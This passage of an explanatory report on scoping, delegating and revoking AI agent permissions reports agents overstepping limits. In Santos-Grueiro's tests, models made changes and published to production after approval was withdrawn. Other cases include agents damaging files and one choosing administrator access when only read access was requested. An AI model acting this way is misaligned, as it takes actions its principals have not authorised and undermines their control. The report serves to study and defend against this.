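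Someone also has to write the contracts. Eight templates covered all 70 tasks in one part of the study, so a team may not have to write each contract from scratch. But Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long it takes to write a contract or whether two people would write the same one. Having a language model write them is risky because the models tested on AuthBench omitted necessary access and included sensitive files.

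Portico's guarantees also depend on every tool call passing through it. If the agent has another route to a file, closing the grant won't keep it out. Command-line tools are hard to check because one line can read a file, change another and contact a remote computer. Portico works out the effects of the commands it recognises, and refuses the rest or requires explicit approval. A permitted call may still be in progress when the grant closes, so a system that handles several calls at once has to recheck the handle just before the call takes effect.

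### Choosing permissions from the task description

Writing a contract for every task may be too much work for an office that gives its agents hundreds of small jobs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a small language model could choose the permissions from the task description instead. In the proposed deployment, the agent gets the permissions when the task starts and loses them when it ends. These permissions last longer than a Portico grant, which may cover only one step.

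The test used an invented company with six departments, 600 written tasks and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Each task listed the permissions it needed. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. An agent received a permission only if its department could have it, the model predicted that the task needed it, and no rule banned combining it with another permission.

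Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Compared with granting everything, limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the points. Adding the model raised this to 84.4%. But the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, and 23 of the 100 test tasks were missing at least one needed permission.

The model mostly erred by granting too few permissions. On its own, it averaged about 4.9 points per task, only about 0.5 of which were for permissions the task didn't need.

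Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten permissions granted were necessary. No version met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission in fewer tasks than the small model at its standard setting (11% versus 21%) but granted an unnecessary one in more (42% versus 23%).

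A person could approve the missing permissions, but with the small model they would have to do so for about one task in five. That many requests could make approval a habit. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent accepted about 93% of permission prompts.

The rules against combinations made no difference while the small model was working. Noyan then tested them as a fallback against an attack that bypasses the model, leaving only the department limits and the rules. The rules reduced risk in three departments and had no effect on it in the others, but they also blocked legitimate work.

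| Department | Risk points removed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31%) |

All 28 blocked tasks in Data and Analytics needed to make web requests. One rule removes that permission from any agent that can also read uploaded files, because such an agent could send a confidential file to an outsider. None of the 28 tasks needed an uploaded file, but the rule still applied because every department's agents had permission to read uploaded files.

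Of the 57 tasks blocked across the three departments, 56 did not need both permissions in the banned pair. A check when permissions are used, like Portico's, should let those tasks through and still stop an agent that tries to use both, although Noyan did not test such a check.

All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study doesn't show how the system performs under attack. An attacker who can alter a task description might cause the model to grant more access, and the agent would then start with permissions that look properly approved.

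### When an outside party holds the permission

Portico can reject an old handle because the agent has to go through Portico to use it. But if the agent gives an outside testing company a key to the project's code, the company can use that key directly with the service that hosts the code, without going through Portico. When the tests pass, Portico can cancel the agent's handles, but the company's key still works.

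Portico may not detect when the company has finished, either. It could treat the end of the agent's task as the closing event, but it would have to ask the host to cancel the key. The host might take a while. Deleted Google keys, for example, kept working for up to 23 minutes. A credential vault would make the company's requests visible again, but only if the company agreed to send them through it.

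In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes moving the check to the service that makes the change. When it acts, the service would confirm that the approval still holds, no matter who sent the request.

The same study shows why it is unsafe to rely on the requester to notice that an approval has ended. Five models had instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions it depended on still held. In 36 runs per model, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions partway through. The table shows, for two of the models, the number of runs in which the model made the change anyway.

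| What the model was told | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Nothing, but it could look up the status | 2 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| A notice of the change | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. An outside company may receive no notice and have no way to look up the status, so even an honest one could keep using a permission that the owner thinks has ended. When the service checked the approval itself, no unauthorised change went through.

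This check is harder when one company records the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the approval service issue a reservation for one exact change. The other service can accept the reservation once, before it expires, without contacting the approval service again. Like a lease, the reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval. If it lasts 60 seconds and each company's clock is accurate to within one second, the change can happen up to 62 seconds after the reservation was issued. Copies of a permission cause a similar delay inside a single system. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes a system in which four of eight gateways could still act on authority that had been withdrawn.

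An expiry time therefore matters more for the testing company's key than for the agent's own handles. The agent's software should still ask the host to cancel the key when the task ends, which will usually be before the key expires. But if the request gets lost or the agent's computer crashes, the key will work until its expiry time, or indefinitely if it has none. A standard token allowance doesn't expire, so an agent that grants one has to send a second transaction to cancel it and then confirm that the allowance is zero.

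## Permissions passed on to others: narrowing and revoking them

The testing company may hand part of the job to a subcontractor or to an agent of its own, which then also needs access to the code. If the company forwards its own key, the recipient can do everything the company can, and the host can't tell the two apart.

A safer practice is attenuation, which means narrowing a permission when passing it on, so that the receiver gets no more than the giver had. This is awkward in OAuth, which was not designed for agents that delegate to other agents and would need several nested tokens for a chain of them (Ibrahim and Li, 2026, *Overlaying Governance*). A company can ask the service to exchange its token for a narrower one, but this takes a network request at every step, according to *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for passing permissions between agents. CAPMAS instead uses macaroons, which are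 tokens that a holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

### How a macaroon works

A macaroon is a token that carries its own list of restrictions, called caveats. Any holder can add a caveat, but nobody can remove one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) builds these tokens with HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute a message's code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

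Suppose Ana's payment service lets her agent spend up to 200 dollars by Friday. Her agent then asks a shopping agent to buy the 25-dollar kettle by Wednesday. In the table, *K* is a root key that only the payment service has, and *id* is the macaroon's identifier.

| Who adds it | Restriction | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | None yet | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*) |
| Payment service | At most 200 dollars in total | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, restriction) |
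| Payment service | Before Friday 18:00 | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, restriction) |
| Ana's agent | At most 25 dollars in total | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, restriction) |
| Ana's agent | Before Wednesday 18:00 | *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, restriction) |

Each code is the key for calculating the next. The payment service gives Ana's agent the identifier, the first two restrictions and *s*₂. The agent can calculate *s*₃ and *s*₄ from these by itself. It then gives the shopping agent the identifier, all four restrictions and *s*₄, but keeps *s*₂.

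To pay, the shopping agent sends its macaroon with the request. The payment service recalculates the chain from *K* and checks that it ends in *s*₄. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

To delete the Wednesday deadline, the shopping agent would have to supply *s*₃, which it can't work out from *s*₄. If it changes 25 dollars to 250, the recalculated chain no longer ends in *s*₄. It can add "at most 1,000 dollars", but the 25-dollar cap still applies. Likewise, if there are several expiry times, the earliest one applies, as Madden (2024) notes in *Macaroons*, a presentation on using macaroons with OAuth.

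Narrowing a permission is also fast. In a Python test by Birgisson and colleagues, adding a restriction to a macaroon took about 55 microseconds and checking a macaroon took about 96. An agent could therefore make a new, narrower macaroon for every subtask.

### What narrowing leaves open

A spending cap is harder to enforce than an expiry time because, as with session keys, the service has to keep track of earlier payments. Splitting a permission among several agents makes this harder. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent allowed to buy one item authorizes two purchasing agents to buy one each. Both stay within their own limits, but together they buy two. Ana's agent could likewise give ten shopping agents 25 dollars each, or 250 dollars in total. All ten macaroons still contain the 200-dollar cap, but the service can enforce it only by adding up the payments from all ten agents.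 The service must also check the remaining amount and reserve the money in one step, or two agents could both spend the last 25 dollars.

A thief who copies the shopping agent's macaroon can use it too, but only within its limits. Checking a macaroon requires *K*, and anyone who knows *K* can make a macaroon with no restrictions, so only the payment service can check them. Madden also lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

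Because agents can narrow macaroons without contacting the service, neither Ana nor the service has a list of who holds them. Saltzer and Schroeder's Doe had the same problem with copied tickets. The service can still cancel every macaroon derived from the original by deleting *K*. To cancel only one branch, the agent has to plan ahead. In Birgisson and colleagues' design, it can add a restriction that requires fresh proof from another service. For example, the shopping agent might need a new confirmation from Ana's server every five minutes. If the server stops issuing them, the macaroon stops working within five minutes, but an outage of that server would also block legitimate payments.

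### A booking that survives cancellation

Revoking a token stops only the requests that still have to present it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an abstract example of work that continues after revocation. A hotel booking could likewise go ahead after the token is revoked.

Ana's agent asks a travel agent, also a program, to book a hotel room. The travel agent places a hold on the room and queues a message telling a worker program to confirm the booking. Ana then changes her mind. Her software cancels the task and receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded. It revokes the token that authorized the booking and sees that her agent's process has ended. But the message is still in the queue, and an hour later the worker confirms the room. The confirmation goes through because the hotel checked the token only when the travel agent placed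 the hold.

A successful reply to a cancellation request does not guarantee that the task has stopped. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls of several agent systems. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, only attempts to cancel a task, and under the Model Context Protocol the receiver may ignore the request. Pausing can also fail to stop some actions. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested 1,000 generated workflows that paused to wait for a decision. The actions that depended on the decision waited, but all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the pause went ahead.

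Zhu and Wang's remedy has three parts:

1. **Retire the root authority.** This is the original permission from which the others derive, here Ana's permission to book travel. A central record marks its current version as retired, so nobody can issue or widen a permission under it. The record also lists every message in transit at that moment.
2. **Block its use at every service.** Each service that could make a change installs a fence, a rule that rejects requests depending on the retired version. Some requests may arrive before the fence is in place. The service has to issue a receipt for each one it accepted, and make sure it can't lead to further changes.
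3. **Account for work in transit.** Each listed message has its own identifier. Someone must show that a fence rejected it, that it expired, or that a known service accepted it and then closed the resulting work.

The last part is necessary because a message could still be in transit when the travel agent truthfully reports that it has nothing left to send and the hotel truthfully reports that it has nothing waiting. The list must also include every service that could act. In the Drift breach, for example, email tokens remained valid after the Salesforce tokens were revoked.

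Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 scripted cases on a local system. The most useful cases compare different responses to the same late action:

| Response | Runs | Late action accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 | 2 |
| Cancel the task and retire the root authority | 1 | 1 |
| Cancel the task, retire the root authority and install a fence | 2 | 0 |

There were too few runs to show how often late actions happen, but they show that the fence stops them. All 17 cases came out as Zhu and Wang expected. None involved a real outside service, and real services may be the main obstacle. The hotel's fence can reject the worker's confirmation only if the confirmation carries a record that it depends on Ana's permission. The travel agent would have to attach that record, and the queue would have to preserve it.

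### When a shared agent has another permission

Ana's software could instead cut off the travel agent and everyone it passed a permission to. But if Ben uses the same travel agent, this would also stop his booking, even though he hasn't withdrawn any permission.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat permissions as a graph in which each grant is an arrow from one party to another. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one unbroken chain of valid grants leads to it from a trusted starting point. If someone withdraws grant *e* from graph *G*, the agents that should lose access are

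*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}).

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that such a chain reaches, and the backslash means "without". Suppose Ana and Ben have each authorised the travel agent, which has authorised the worker. If Ana withdraws her grant, a chain from Ben still reaches both agents, so *T* is empty. If Ben had never made a grant, *T* would contain both agents, even if they belonged to different companies.

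Databases have long worked this way within a single system. If two users have given a third the same privilege, PostgreSQL's *REVOKE* command lets each withdraw only their own grant, so the third user keeps the privilege if only one of them withdraws it. VERA extends the rule to agents run by different organisations, using signed records that each of them can check without asking a central authority.

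Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In 320 cases, someone withdrew a grant from a shared agent that still had another valid grant. VERA kept the agent's access in all of these cases, while deleting everything downstream removed it every time. Deleting access only within one organisation left at least one agent with access it should have lost in all 880 withdrawals that should have affected another organisation.

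VERA's perfect score mostly confirms that the software calculates the formula correctly, since the formula defines the right answer. The 500 runs were 25 set-ups repeated 20 times each. The researchers' survey of 28 outside LangGraph applications is better evidence that the problem could be common. Of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted, 31 had a component with more than one incoming link, but these links show how programs connect and don't show who authorised whom.

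Programs can also make mistakes when several grants are withdrawn at once. If Ana and Ben have each granted access, removing either grant alone leaves the travel agent with the other. A program that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the answers will therefore conclude that the travel agent keeps its access even when both grants are gone. In randomly generated graphs, this mistake left at least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21% of the sampled cases. The program can avoid it by removing all the withdrawn grants before recalculating who still has access. This matters most after a break-in, when an administrator may cancel many grants together.

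VERA determines whether the travel agent keeps its access, but not whether it may finish Ana's booking. The travel agent should not complete that booking just because Ben has authorised it to do other work. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, a piece of work can continue only if another current permission is sufficient for exactly that work and the system records the switch to that permission. If Ben had separately authorised this booking, it could go ahead under his permission. If the booking needed approval from both of them, Ana's withdrawal would end it. VERA's formula doesn't cover approvals that several people must give together.

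### Checking authority when an action takes effect

A fence works because the service checks authority when it makes the change, whereas Portico can check only calls that pass through it. Trusting the agent to notice a withdrawal is much less reliable. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of withdrawn approvals and other changed conditions, a notice stopped nearly all unauthorised changes by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Results for the other three models were more mixed. The table shows how often each made the change anyway.

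| What the model was told | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 of 36 | 34 of 36 | 17 of 22 |
| Nothing, but it could look up the status | 26 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 17 of 27 |
| A notice of the change | 15 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 0 of 23 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests, so its results are harder to compare with the others.

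Telling the models that permissions had changed helped all of them, but a status tool helped only if they used it. Qwen never checked the status after the change, and Gemma did so in only 6 of 36 runs. Even without a status tool or a notice, the agents could have discovered 14 of the 36 permission changes with their ordinary tools for reading records. Gemma still made the unauthorised change in 13 of those 14 runs, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8.

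A notice can also come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, the model had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it, so a better-written notice would not have prevented those 12 failures.

Ordinary tests of an agent's work can miss its use of a revoked permission. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change in all 12 of their runs. These runs still got full marks because the benchmark's scorer compares only the final database with the expected one.

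In another experiment, agents had to fix a software bug, test the fix and publish it to production, the version that customers use. Before they published, the owner withdrew permission to publish there without telling them. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published anyway in all 12 runs where the service did not check the permission. In the 12 runs where it did check, it blocked publication to production every time. The agents then published to a separately authorised test site in 11 of those runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. At least for these models, the work could still be useful after a last-minute refusal.

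The service also has to check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. One approval is still valid but covers version 7, while another covers version 8 but its owner has withdrawn it. If the service checks separately whether any approval is valid and whether any approval matches the current version, both checks will pass, although nobody currently permits the change.

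Santos-Grueiro also reviewed 17 security flaws that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had fixed. In 12, the software did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Checking only whether an approval was still valid would have missed the first 12. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the review provides little evidence of how common such mistakes are in other products.

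### What revocation can't undo or confirm

None of these methods takes back data that a service already has, such as a copy of Ana's passport. Zhu and Wang also exclude undoing changes that a service accepted before its fence was in place. If the hotel had already confirmed the room, Ana would need to cancel the booking under the hotel's terms.

Some permissions also can't be confirmed as closed, because the service offers no way to list pending work, block an old permission or prove that it has expired. From outside, a hotel system with one forgotten message looks the same as one with none. Zhu and Wang's software therefore reports "indeterminate" for these services, however long they have been silent. It also reports "indeterminate" when a service is unreachable, so a single permanent outage can prevent the software from ever confirming that the permission is closed.

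It is easier to find out what a service offers before granting it access. Token allowances do fairly well here because they are public, except for signed permits that nobody has submitted yet. If a service can't list or block pending work but does enforce an expiry time, a short expiry at least limits how long Ana has to wait. The service has to check the expiry when it confirms the booking. If the hotel checks it only when placing the hold, Ana can still be charged for a room because of the message in the queue, even after her permission has expired.

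## How reviewers should treat grants of authority

A reviewer is a person or program that decides whether an agent may take an action. A reviewer that assesses a grant as if it were a payment will miss most of what the grant allows.

### What a reviewer can't see at the time

A grant may have no immediate effect. Ana's coffee permit did not change any balance when the agent granted it, but its authority closure included a transfer to a thief a month later. A reviewer would not have found the danger by looking more closely at what the agent had just done.

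The grantor is never asked to approve those later uses. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that offer only "Allow Once" and "Always Allow" when an agent wants to send email. Someone who picks "Always Allow" while the agent is sending a customer a brochure also approves every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment. That permission goes to the user's own agent, whose software at least handles each request. An outside application sends its requests directly to the service, so the grantor may see none of them.

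Grants also accumulate, but reviewers have no running total of them, as they would with payments from an account. Two grants that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of a rule under which one party may read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. A reviewer who sees only the latest request can't apply that rule, so each request should come with a list of open grants.

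### Withdrawing a grant and recovering a payment

The best argument for reviewing grants of authority less strictly than payments is that the principal can withdraw a grant but often can't recover a payment. Reviewers have limited attention, and it seems sensible to focus it on actions that nobody can undo.

But withdrawing a permission helps only if it happens before the damage, which may leave very little time. At the Brazilian tyre shop, charges built up at $7,500 an hour, so the owner would have had to notice and stop the thief within 12 seconds to lose no more than $25, the price of the kettle.

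A purchase can be easier to undo than the access that came with it. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that buys a service and then gets a refund, but the credential that came with the service still works. A reviewer who checks only the account balance would miss the remaining access.

Some products don't let users withdraw a permission. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one, Claude Cowork, users who had let the agent read or delete files in a folder could not revoke that access within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions kept it, and users could reopen them. They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

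The objection holds for some grants. If a colleague's application may add events to Ana's calendar, the worst it can do is fill the calendar with junk, which she would see and could delete. A transfer of her savings deserves far more attention than that grant. A reviewer can allow for both cases by rating a grant by the hardest-to-undo action it permits, rather than by how easily the grant itself can be ended.

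### Limits on what an agent may grant

An agent may be allowed to hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work without being allowed to pass them on. Tomašev and colleagues suggest meta-permissions, which control what permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent can be good at a task without being able to judge who else is trustworthy. Ana's agent might sort her mail well and still be a poor judge of an unfamiliar accounting application. They suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before it delegates. The verifier would check the plan and approve the transfer of permissions.

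Attenuation, the rule that an agent can only narrow the permissions it passes on, is too weak by itself, because an agent with full access to a mailbox could still give someone read access to all of it. A meta-permission, which limits what the agent may grant, could forbid it to give anyone access to mail while letting it share calendar entries with colleagues. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar legal rule, under which the document that governs an agent states in advance whether the agent may delegate and within what scope.

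The timing of the check also matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that checks work when the agent hands it to a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job. Inside the subagent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything it asks for looks authorised. A reviewer that checked only there would miss requests the user had never made.

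### A second decision when something new arrives

Zhu and Wang want a separate decision whenever an action brings in a new credential, service, account or agent. In their example, a task may spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, seller and receipt are all correct, so the purchase passes every check, even though the machine comes with an administrator's credential.

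In this design, a new resource first goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it. Software then reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can actually do. It releases the resource only after comparing this with the limits of the task, taking into account what the agent already holds. Amazon Web Services already makes a similar distinction, since permission to launch a machine does not include permission to give it a particular role, which is an identity with its own access rights.

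A spending limit can't replace this decision, because an agent could enrol four free helpers under different names, spend nothing, and still break a rule that allows only one. In 60 scripted cases, the design accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, so the result mainly shows that the rules work as intended. Providers must also supply trustworthy records of what a resource can do, which is the harder requirement, and the resource stays locked until they do.

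Some products already have specific rules for grants. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends that an agent always ask immediately before changing account permissions, sharing settings or "persistent access such as API keys". The user's original instruction can be enough for moving a file or logging in to a site. The guide applies the same always-ask rule to purchases and deletions, and it doesn't set separate questions for grants. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an independent guide to Anthropic's automatic reviewer, lists granting permissions on a code project among the actions the reviewer blocks by default.

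### What people do with permission prompts

Sending grants to a person helps only if the person considers them. Tu and Tu cite a 93% acceptance rate for prompts, a figure that comes from Anthropic's description of its reviewer. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are presumably harmless.

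Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed each tester a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and testers refused only six that it missed.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers were working in a practice environment, and people may take more care with their own accounts. A shell command is also probably harder to judge than a plain request to open a mailbox. Even so, a 5% refusal rate is so low that a company shouldn't rely on its staff to catch a bad grant among dozens of routine prompts.

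Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan often means asking for changes, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Still, people seem to engage more with an occasional question about the whole job than with frequent questions about single steps.

Frequent prompts also lead people to create standing permissions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

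### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of prompts could decide once and let software apply the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

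| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model flags actions for approval | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. The difference was statistically significant compared with the group that approved every action, but not compared with the model's group after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers' times did not differ significantly from those of the group that approved every action.

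Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Ten people chose "never" for private information, which blocked both attempts to read it. The 23 who chose "ask" approved 32 of 46 such attempts. Choosing "never" was therefore much safer than choosing "ask", though the people who chose it may have been more cautious to begin with.

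None of the seven actions gave a third party lasting access, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about grants. But it suggests that "ask me first" is a weak default for something as serious as mailbox access. A meta-permission that forbids such grants unless the user takes some effort to make an exception would probably protect people better.

Michael and Roesner found that users of commercial agents typically had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely control. Even the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let a model, rather than the user, approve an action such as creating an email draft.

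### Whether agents ask at the right time

Prompts also depend on the agent stopping to ask. AuthorizationBench found that agents overstepped less in runs where they consulted the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured how often agents ask, using 156 short scenarios and ten models. Each scenario gives the model an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model judges whether to act, ask permission, request missing information or refuse. In a second test, the model carries out 48 of the same scenarios with simulated tools.

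Every model asked the user less often when acting with tools than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the runs with tools. The cause of the drop is unknown because the two tests differed in several ways. With tools, for example, the model had to come up with the action itself, and nothing in the task mentioned permission. Even so, a developer shouldn't rely on a model's cautious answers in a questionnaire.

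The models were also less likely to act when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. This caution is usually good, but it could backfire with grants, since an agent might treat a permission as safe merely because someone can revoke it.

Explicit rules helped a great deal. When a written policy settled the matter, three of the models made the right decision in at least 97% of cases, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. An instruction such as "ask before giving any outside party lasting access" is therefore worth including, but it is not enough against an attacker. Most of Hossen's attacks on neutral pages succeeded despite a similar instruction.

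The rule should therefore also be enforced by software that the model can't override. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, explains that a user's explicit "ask" rules still force a prompt when the automatic reviewer is on. The reviewer alone is less certain to catch a bad grant. It once stopped an agent that chose a full administrator role when the request was for read-only billing access. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action.

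### A worked review: an accountant and a mailbox

The procedure below is a synthesis of the sources. None of them sets it out in this form, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Suppose Ana runs a small shop. On 1 November, she asks her agent to get this year's invoices to her accountant for a tax return due on 31 January. The agent finds that the accountant uses an application that can collect invoices from a mailbox. The agent asks Ana for permission to connect the application to her mail.

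**Compare the request with the grant.** The reviewer writes down what Ana asked for and what the connection would make possible.

| | What Ana asked for | What the grant makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Her accountant | The application's maker, and anyone who steals its tokens |
| Messages | About 60 invoices | All 40,000 messages, and every future one |
| Operations | Reading | Reading, sending and deleting |
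| Time | Until 31 January | Until someone revokes it |

The mailbox also receives password-reset links, so someone who can read it may be able to get into Ana's other accounts. Her request doesn't come close to authorizing that.

**Reviewers should check whether the task can be done without a grant.** The agent could email the 60 invoices to the accountant. If it picks the wrong files or the wrong address, the damage is limited to those files. For a single tax return, email is the better choice, and the reviewer could refuse the grant without reviewing it further.

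**If a grant is still necessary, the agent should set its terms.** Suppose ten more invoices will arrive each month and the accountant wants them as they come in. The agent can set up a separate mailbox, have Ana's mail service copy only the invoices there, and give the application access to that mailbox alone.

| Term | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The application the accountant names when Ana phones a number she already has | The mail provider, which issues the token to that application |
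| Scope | Read only, invoice mailbox only | The mail provider |
| Cap | About 90 invoices by the end of January | The separate mailbox, which contains nothing else |
| End date | 31 January | A scheduled revocation, if the provider offers no expiry |
| Onward delegation | None | The accountant's agreement with Ana |
| Named reviewer | Ana, on 1 December and 31 January | A calendar reminder |

The last column is important because Ana can't rely on a term that nobody enforces. The ban on onward delegation is the weakest term because, once the application has read an invoice, Ana has no technical way to stop its maker from passing the contents on. That is a good reason to limit what is in the mailbox.

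Copying new invoices automatically is itself a standing arrangement. If the filter is too broad, private messages will end up in the wrong mailbox, so Ana should look through that mailbox before she connects the application.

A confirmation prompt should ask one clear question that Ana can answer with yes or no. OpenAI recommends that a confirmation explain the action and its risk, without bundling in unclear future steps. Ana's prompt could state that the application will be able to read and copy every invoice in this mailbox until 31 January, and that ending its access won't recover the copies. In Pochampally's tests, a plain "yes" led to the action after 97.5% of simple permission questions, but after only 65% of questions that offered an alternative.

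**Reviewers should check what the grant contains.** Zhu and Wang propose keeping a new resource locked until software has read its actual powers. That isn't possible here, because the provider gives the tokens directly to the application as soon as Ana agrees. Before she agrees, the agent can compare the scopes on the consent screen with the approved terms, and right afterwards it can check the account's list of connected applications. If the application later asks to send mail as well, that is a new grant and needs a new review.

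On 31 January, Ana's software revokes the access and confirms that the application is no longer on the list. If the tax return is late, Ana can approve another month. In January she may well be tempted to leave the permission open just in case, since that would be easier.

### The costs of separate review

A review like this takes several minutes, too long for every small permission. Suppose Ana's agent takes 200 actions a day, and ten are grants. If she had to review every action, she would reach 50 prompts a quarter of the way through the day. By 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. If she reviewed only the grants, she would take five days to reach 50. Anthropic measured the decline in refusals within single sessions, so spreading the prompts out may help even more than this comparison suggests, but nobody has tested this on grants.

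Ten careful reviews a day is still too many, but better choices in the prompt can reduce the number. Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers options such as allowing file searches only in the current folder, and asks again when a later request exceeds the chosen limit. In a study, 16 people chose lasting permissions with such limits 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones in the ordinary design. In recordings of 50 real sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of 291 requests that crossed a limit. The study was small, and choosing limited permissions more often is safer only if the limits are narrow.

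Software could also learn from a person's earlier answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used answers from 205 people to predict whether a user would share a piece of data, and their predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Being wrong about one time in seven may be tolerable when a shop wants a delivery address, but it is too often when the request is for access to a mailbox. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. A program that learns from approvals given out of fatigue would turn them into a lasting policy.

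Waiting for approval can also delay long tasks. If an agent needs to make a grant at two in the morning and Ana wakes at eight, the work that depends on it waits six hours. Asking at the start would avoid the delay, but the agent may not yet know which application it will need, so Ana would be approving something vague. She could instead approve limits in advance, such as read access to the invoice mailbox, for her accountant only, until 31 January. The agent could then make grants within those limits overnight and do other work if a grant fell outside them.

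Each end date also creates another interruption. In open banking, many customers who apparently still wanted a service failed to renew on time, and Ana could miss her reminder while the accountant is waiting for an invoice. An occasional missed invoice is an acceptable result of putting an end date on mailbox access, since the agent can email the invoice instead. A yearly check may be enough for a calendar that contains only opening hours.
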